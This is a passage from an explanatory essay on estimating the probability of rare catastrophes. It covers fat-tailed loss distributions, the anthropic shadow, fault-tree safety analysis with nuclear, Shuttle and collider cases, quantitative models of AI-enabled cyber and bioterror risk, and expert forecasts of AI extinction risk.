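Some analysts have extended these curves to human extinction. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of world population. The author fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years and used each to estimate the yearly chance of extinction. The median estimate was zero, the mean was 0.6 per cent and the 95th percentile was about 5 per cent. The author rejects the last figure because, at that rate, humanity would almost certainly have died out between 1400 and 2000. The generalised Pareto distribution gave 0.035 per cent a year, or about 3.4 per cent over a century.

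The choice of data matters as much as the choice of distribution. The post cites Stephen Clare's estimate of a 0.95 per cent chance that war causes extinction between 2023 and 2099, or about 1 in 8,000 a year. A simple power law gives a similar result when it is fitted to the worst 48 per cent of years. It gives about 1 in 100 billion a year when it is fitted to only the worst 32 years, which is over ten million times lower.

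The author trusts the second figure because it comes from the years closest in severity to the event in question, but there are reasons to doubt it. The worst year in the data killed just under 1 per cent of humanity, so either fit has to extrapolate to an event about a hundred times as deadly. The worst years also belong to a single war, the Thirty Years' War, so they are not independent evidence. They rank highest only because of a correction for missing records, based on a guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, that the records from around 1630 captured less than a tenth of all deaths. Brecke warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

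### Terrorism

Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found an α of about 1.4. They estimated that the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 over that period had been between 11 and 35 per cent, depending partly on which curve they fitted to the tail, even though September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next worst attack. The result was similar when they used only the attacks up to 1998, so an analyst in that year could have known that an attack of this size was far from impossible.

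### Cyber losses

Insurers worry about cyber attacks and software failures that hit thousands of companies at once. One list has 24 large events of this kind in thirty years and only six in the last decade, too few to fit a tail. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller events of the same type in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims that shared a cause, such as one faulty software update, and to name the cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of the linked claims by hand and found four errors.

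Claims show what an insurer owes rather than the full loss, so the study ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims it had from each year. All four known catastrophes from the period ranked in the top ten. The largest, the 2023 breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit, cost about $1 billion.

A power law with α = 0.74 passed their test of fit. A log-normal fit slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. Under the power law, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. They expect an event the size of MOVEit every 4 years, one ten times as large every 28 years and one a hundred times as large every 206 years. They estimate that the largest of these would cost $100 billion to $250 billion and consider it insurable, since five natural disasters in the past twenty years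 have each cost more than $100 billion.

The 206-year wait is an average over 10,000 fits to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also makes the risk look smaller than averaging yearly chances would. If half the fits gave 20 years and half gave 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6 per cent, or once in 38 years. The estimate also assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a rough check against history, the fit predicts one event at least ten times as costly as MOVEit in 28 years, but there were nine. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82 per cent of the losses on the list came between 1998 and 2004, so either conditions have improved since then or a run of quiet years has made the tail look thinner than it is.

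| Harm | Study | Tail index α | An event ten times as large is rarer by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 | 4.1 |
| Epidemics, intensity | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| Conflicts, all deaths | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| Wars between states, battle deaths | Clauset | 0.53 | 3.4 |
| Terrorist attacks, deaths | Clauset and Woodard | 1.4 | 25 |
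| Cyber events, victims | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 | 5.5 |

### Losses from AI

According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), catastrophic AI losses have been too rare to show how likely extreme losses are to occur together, so insurers can only estimate this using data from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and similar events.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. They caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

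They also see signs that the tail is getting fatter. In their 2022 example, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions, and families had begun to sue AI companies over deaths. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the examples do show the trend.

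The rise from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions may not reflect a fatter tail. The largest loss in a year tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the tail stays the same. If incidents double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, and with α = 1 the largest would typically be eight times as large. The actual rise is far steeper, but the chatbot case was famous for being odd and was probably not the largest AI loss of 2022. A court may also reduce or reject the sums claimed in a lawsuit.

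The better reason to expect a fat tail is that many users depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues say three providers supply over 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with hurricanes and pandemics, where the trigger comes from outside and insurers can measure its intensity. Insurers have no measure like wind speed for the intensity of a faulty model update.

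AI also changes faster than loss records accumulate. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, a claim from three years ago would involve a system that could complete tasks only about one five-hundredth as long as today's systems can.

### What survivors can't observe

No historical record could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of the worst risks. Suppose that a catastrophe had a chance P of happening in some past period and that, if it happened, it had a chance Q of preventing anyone from being here now. Among the histories that do lead to observers, the share containing the catastrophe is

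P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, the catastrophe was as likely as not, but only 9 per cent of surviving histories contain it. As Q approaches 1, this share goes to zero whatever the value of P, so observers who estimated the risk from their own past would always find it negligible. The effect is strongest for events that almost nobody survives, such as very large asteroid impacts, and weak for wars and epidemics of the size on record. Evidence from elsewhere, such as craters on the Moon, is largely free of this bias.

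The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that there is any such bias. For example, we can compare two theories, one with P = 0.5 and the other with P = 0.1, when Q is 0.9 and the past contains no catastrophe. If our survival counts as evidence, the theories give a clean record probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The odds in favor of the safer theory then rise by a factor of 1.8, as they would after any other clean record. If we take our existence for granted, we compare only histories with survivors, where the probabilities of a clean record are 0.91 and 0.99, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.09.

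The shadow therefore appears only if our existence doesn't count as evidence. Counting it seems more natural, since a dangerous world would have been less likely to contain us. But the same reasoning also favours theories that imply more observers, sometimes so strongly that many philosophers find the result absurd. Philosophers have not settled the question.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate a limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were a constant μ, the probability of surviving that long would be (1 − μ)^200,000. This probability is 10 per cent if μ is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000. The paper concludes that the natural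 risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

An anthropic shadow could weaken this argument, because any species that estimates its own extinction risk must have survived so far. The paper that derived the bounds examined this possibility and concluded that it was unlikely to affect them. The bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammal species, which are free of this bias because people can observe those extinctions.

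The limit applies only to dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the 3/n rule, surviving that long is compatible with an annual chance of extinction from nuclear war of up to 3.7 per cent.

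## Safety calculations and the chance that they are wrong

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to provide useful records. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the rates of these common failures to estimate the frequency of the rare accident. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the method developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century.

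The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all of the smaller failures it joins must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

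Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power once every ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If both fail, the operators have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the core melts. The yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1, or one in a million. No failure in the chain is rarer than one in a hundred, so engineers can get the inputs from ordinary maintenance records.

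Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the generators fail independently. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails given that the first has. That second chance may be far above 0.01 if both generators use the same bad fuel or stand in the same flooded basement. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables every generator at once. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and adding a third generator only lowers the chance of losing them all to about 0.0010.

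| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

With two generators, the yearly chance of a meltdown rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 90,000. No one could detect this from the records of either generator alone, because each still fails 1 time in 100.

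In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems together. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

### Calculation against experience

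The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the risk of a nuclear accident killing a thousand people with the risk of a meteorite doing so.

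A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study's margins of error were much too small. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The accident doesn't show that the 1 in 20,000 was wrong. American power reactors have now run for somewhat under 5,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), with one meltdown at a large commercial plant. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 22 per cent. The American record is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900 per reactor-year, so it can't settle whether the study's estimate was right.

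The worldwide record looks worse. The study's rate implies about one meltdown in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years so far, but five reactors at large power stations have melted down in three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). At the study's rate, the chance of three or more accidents is 8 per cent. The chance of five or more meltdowns is only 0.4 per cent, but this figure treats the three at Fukushima as independent, which is the same mistake as with the generators. The study was also of two American plants, so the failure of a Soviet design at Chernobyl is weak evidence against it. Even so, the worldwide rate has probably been higher than 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, especially as several early and experimental reactors also suffered partial meltdowns.

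Designers of newer reactors often claim a meltdown rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, or lower. At 1 in 100,000, 400 such reactors would have a meltdown once every 250 years on average.

The Space Shuttle's record was shorter, but it was enough to show that managers' estimate of the risk was far too low. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

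*Challenger* broke up on the Space Shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 22 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about one in a million at the managers' estimate and 39 per cent at the engineers'. This record rules out a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, but it is too short to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50.

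Feynman also described how managers reasoned about the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and the managers concluded that it had a safety factor of three. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Engineers can allow for the shared causes they have thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider the mistakes that nobody has noticed. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

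P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed.

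The same applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because the second term remains even when P(X|A) is zero. The correction hardly matters for more likely accidents. The same two values would raise the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 by only 2 per cent.

To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. When astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, Newton's mechanics is the theory. The model applies it to a particular asteroid, with a measured position and speed, and leaves out whatever seems not to matter. The calculations then produce a number. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate for the question, and C that the calculations are correct, then

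P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C).

The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two kinds. The probability that the model is adequate is conditional on T because the model's adequacy depends on the theory's.

Each of the three has failed in practice. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

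Ord and colleagues use hospital dosing errors to estimate how often calculations go wrong. Staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though such mistakes can kill. Risk analysts are probably more careful, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one error per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results had errors. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to one statistical model, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals.

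This evidence shows that errors are common, but it is a weaker guide to how often they overturn a conclusion. Most rounding errors, for example, are harmless. If every slip counts as a flaw, P(¬A) is high but P(X|¬A) is low, because most flawed arguments still reach the right answer. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion lowers P(¬A) and raises P(X|¬A). An analyst who takes P(¬A) from the first definition and P(X|¬A) from the second will overstate the risk.

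### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared three disasters. A collision might tip space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might create a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Or it might create a black hole that would consume the planet.

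The standard reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many of them far more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars. This is in effect the 3/n rule with a very large n. The argument works only if natural collisions are like the collider's, but the two differ in how fast their products move. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving very fast and so would be less likely to react with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so their products can be much slower.

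In a 1999 paper, Dar and colleagues set an upper limit on the risk from strangelets at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, which would end up inside new stars and destroy them. The observed rate of exploding stars therefore limits how common dangerous strangelets can be. From this limit, they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

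The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. They conclude that this possibility of error would easily outweigh the risk estimate, which is true if the chance of disaster given an error is above about 1 in 1.5 million.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case did not account for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

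The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened in 2008 at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised the question of whether a collider could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), traces how the answer changed. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one, under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. A prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004, and CERN commissioned new work.

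The resulting paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008, gave three arguments for safety. First, several theories imply that small black holes evaporate quickly. Second, if they don't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and we would have seen the damage. Third, if they are stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would also grow quickly inside white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to trap the black holes that cosmic rays make, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs far older than they could be if black holes were consuming them.

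Ord and colleagues consider the three arguments together much stronger than any one of them, because each covers cases where the one before it fails. How much stronger depends on whether they could fail together. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. If a tenth of the failures were shared, as with the generators, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. The evidence from old stars differs in kind from the theory of evaporation, which makes a shared failure less likely. But the same two authors wrote all three arguments and used much of the same physics throughout.

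Johnson adds that the reviewers were not independent of the project. All five members of CERN's safety group, including Mangano, worked in its theory division, and Giddings already had an approved visiting position there. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. Johnson also describes a 2007 test in which one of the collider's magnet units burst because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. This shows that repeated expert review can miss an elementary error, although it is not evidence about black holes.

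Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the argument is flawed, P(¬A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, P(X|¬A), has to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without further argument. They called the numbers illustrative and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as the final assessment of the risk.

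The collider's own record adds little evidence of safety. From a decade of running without disaster, we can conclude only that the yearly chance of one is below about 30 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

### Objections to the formula

An unnoticed error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is already one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. This is usually right, but the formula raises the estimate only if P(X|¬A) is greater than P(X|A), and a report based on cautious assumptions may already have overstated the risk. For the American collider, correcting the flaw lowered the limit by a factor of two thousand.

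The complaint that nobody knows P(X|¬A) is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. They ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, and then for a reason to believe that it is that low. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to run the experiment, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the risk. With P(¬A) at 1 in 10,000, a P(X|¬A) of one in a thousand adds one in ten million to the probability of disaster, while one in a billion adds practically nothing. A flawed safety report is not in itself evidence of danger, so P(X|¬A) depends on how plausible the disaster would be if the report had never existed. The argument shows that a reported risk of one in a billion is too confident, but the one in a million in Ord and colleagues' example depends on numbers they chose.

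Others worry that the argument would apply even to harmless acts, since nobody can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A collider differs because physicists have described ways it might cause a disaster. However, people can always invent a mechanism for something harmless, and they will disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

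Ord and colleagues' argument could itself be wrong. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that reports should be taken at face value, the reported one in a billion still becomes about one in ten million. They do not claim that very small probabilities are always unreliable. Lotteries depend on such probabilities, and the model used to calculate them is simple and has been tested many times.

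They therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that separate teams study the problem using different theories. If a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, those predictions can be checked against accidents that have happened.

### Models of AI misuse

Researchers have recently begun to build such calculations for AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that the classical method suits general-purpose AI poorly because it assumes analysts can list the ways a system might fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method in which assessors break each scenario into steps and then choose one of nine bands of likelihood instead of an exact probability, though other researchers have published numerical estimates.

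Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack. For each, the expected yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They asked for the probability of each step given success in the previous one, which avoids the simplest form of the generator mistake.

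Nine human experts estimated how AI would change the inputs for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. A language model playing five experts made the same kind of estimates for this scenario and eight others. Both groups worked from scores on two sets of hacking tasks. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts' did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The mean of the human estimates lay above the middle half of the distribution, which is typical of a fat tail.

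The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI. This cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The inputs also go out of date quickly. The model they took as the best on one of the two task sets solved 55 per cent of the tasks, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93 per cent.

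That later score comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), who used a similar formula for cyber attacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. They set most of the inputs themselves and gave each a single value, except for the present cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the estimated harm varies in proportion, from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year, which reflects the uncertainty in only that one input.

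Anterola and colleagues also left out any benefit to defenders. If AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They firmly claim only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. That figure is far below their estimates, but the claim still depends on their assumptions about how much AI increases the number and success of attacks. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to give any number.

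*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that a single person or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities: how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share of those would overcome the practical obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. The inputs come from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

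Without AI help, he puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. He then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the chance rises to about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000 and a similarly wide range.

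Much of that width comes from the tail of the distribution of epidemic death tolls. Righetti compared estimates of the average death toll from several sources, including the power law that Marani and colleagues fitted to past epidemics. Most of the estimates were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

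His central figures for expected deaths are also medians of simulated results, but an expected value is a mean. If the results are roughly log-normal, his ranges imply means about four times as high, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it.

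## Expert estimates of catastrophes without precedent

Several inputs to these models of AI misuse are judgements, because there is no data on how criminals will use future AI systems. Human extinction caused by AI is harder to model. It has never happened, so there is no data to fit a tail to, and specialists disagree about how it would happen, so any fault tree would be one group's opinion. Estimates of its probability therefore have to come from asking people.

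Structured elicitation means asking experts for estimates under fixed rules. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a version that engineers and volcanologists have used for decades. It begins with calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer nine times in ten, with a 5 per cent chance that the answer falls below the range and a 5 per cent chance that it falls above.

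Suppose Anna's ranges miss the true value on two of ten questions, once on each side, while Ben's miss on five, four times because the true value was above his range. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If the other true values fall fairly evenly around the middle estimates, Anna scores about 0.83 and Ben about 0.006. The organiser then weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that nobody can earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. If Anna's and Ben's ranges are equally narrow, her answer to the real question counts about 130 times as much as his.

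Judging forecasters by their track records works less well for extinction, because it takes too long to find out whether very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose that Anna gives each of 100 unlikely, independent events a 1 per cent chance and Ben gives each a 0.001 per cent chance. Even if Anna is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the events happens, and Ben will then score slightly better. Someone who is good at questions about next year may also have no special skill at questions about 2100.

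### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is their sum divided by three, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, and the median is the middle estimate.

| Method | Combined estimate | If the lowest answer were 0.00001% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 3.7% |
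| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.22% | 0.05% |

The arithmetic mean is 17 times the geometric mean. Under a regulatory limit of 2 per cent, the activity would fail on the arithmetic mean and pass on the other two.

The arithmetic mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, and the answer of 10 per cent accounts for 91 per cent of the result. Similarly, when α was uncertain, the fattest plausible tail accounted for almost all of the estimated probability. The geometric mean treats the answers as noisy estimates of one quantity, with errors that multiply rather than add, but a single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero. The median would still be 1 per cent if the most worried expert had said 90 per cent.

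Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which also gives 0.22 per cent here. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it doubles the combined odds too, which isn't true of the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. But the geometric mean suits experts who share a theory and whose estimates differ because of noise. People who disagree about AI extinction mostly hold rival theories, which favours the arithmetic mean, as long as the high estimates are serious.

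### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get careful estimates of extinction risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accuracy over short time horizons, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part, and that participants earned rewards both for their own accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

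Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, which gave them a reason to think hard about the consensus rather than the truth.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
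|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

(For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who specialise in that risk.)

The experts' median estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but six times theirs for extinction. The experts' medians make extinction about a third as likely as catastrophe, compared with a ninth for the superforecasters. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how much of the risk lies in the most extreme outcomes, for which records of past disasters are least useful.

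Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to converge after talking to each other, but months of argument hardly moved either side on AI. The institute later tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent weeks on that subject alone. The worried half's final median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, both close to where they had started.

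Some of the gap may come from who took part. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, while superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where predicting little change is usually right.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-run questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 25 per cent, and the superforecasters 10 per cent. For example, the experts put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025.

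This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the pace of AI. The evidence is weak because all four questions depended on the same run of progress, and it has little bearing on extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also discusses the questions due in 2030, which the institute hopes will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views of extinction risk. Some of those questions concern actual harm. For instance, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

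Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to such estimates altogether in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. A forecast of extinction fails this test in practice, since nobody would be alive to score it if it came true. Forecasts of smaller steps toward extinction can be scored, but only if the forecaster says what those steps are.

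### Odds and percentages

The institute also surveyed members of the public with college degrees. When it asked one group for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 2 per cent. It asked another group for odds, in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of familiar rare events. That group's median was about 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

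Neither number probably measures a settled opinion. On a percentage scale, most people answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and writes "1%" has overstated it by a factor of ten thousand. The odds format avoids this problem, but the examples may have lowered the answers by hinting at what the organisers expected. The test changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects.

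With a limit of one in a million, the answers to one version of the question would put the risk well below the limit, while the answers to the other would put it at 20,000 times the limit. The experts and superforecasters had more practice with probabilities and had months to think, so a change of wording would probably affect their estimates less. But a survey that asks busy people for a percentage could have the same problem.

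### Surveys about AI

The most widely quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction, or to an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses the 1,321 answers. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

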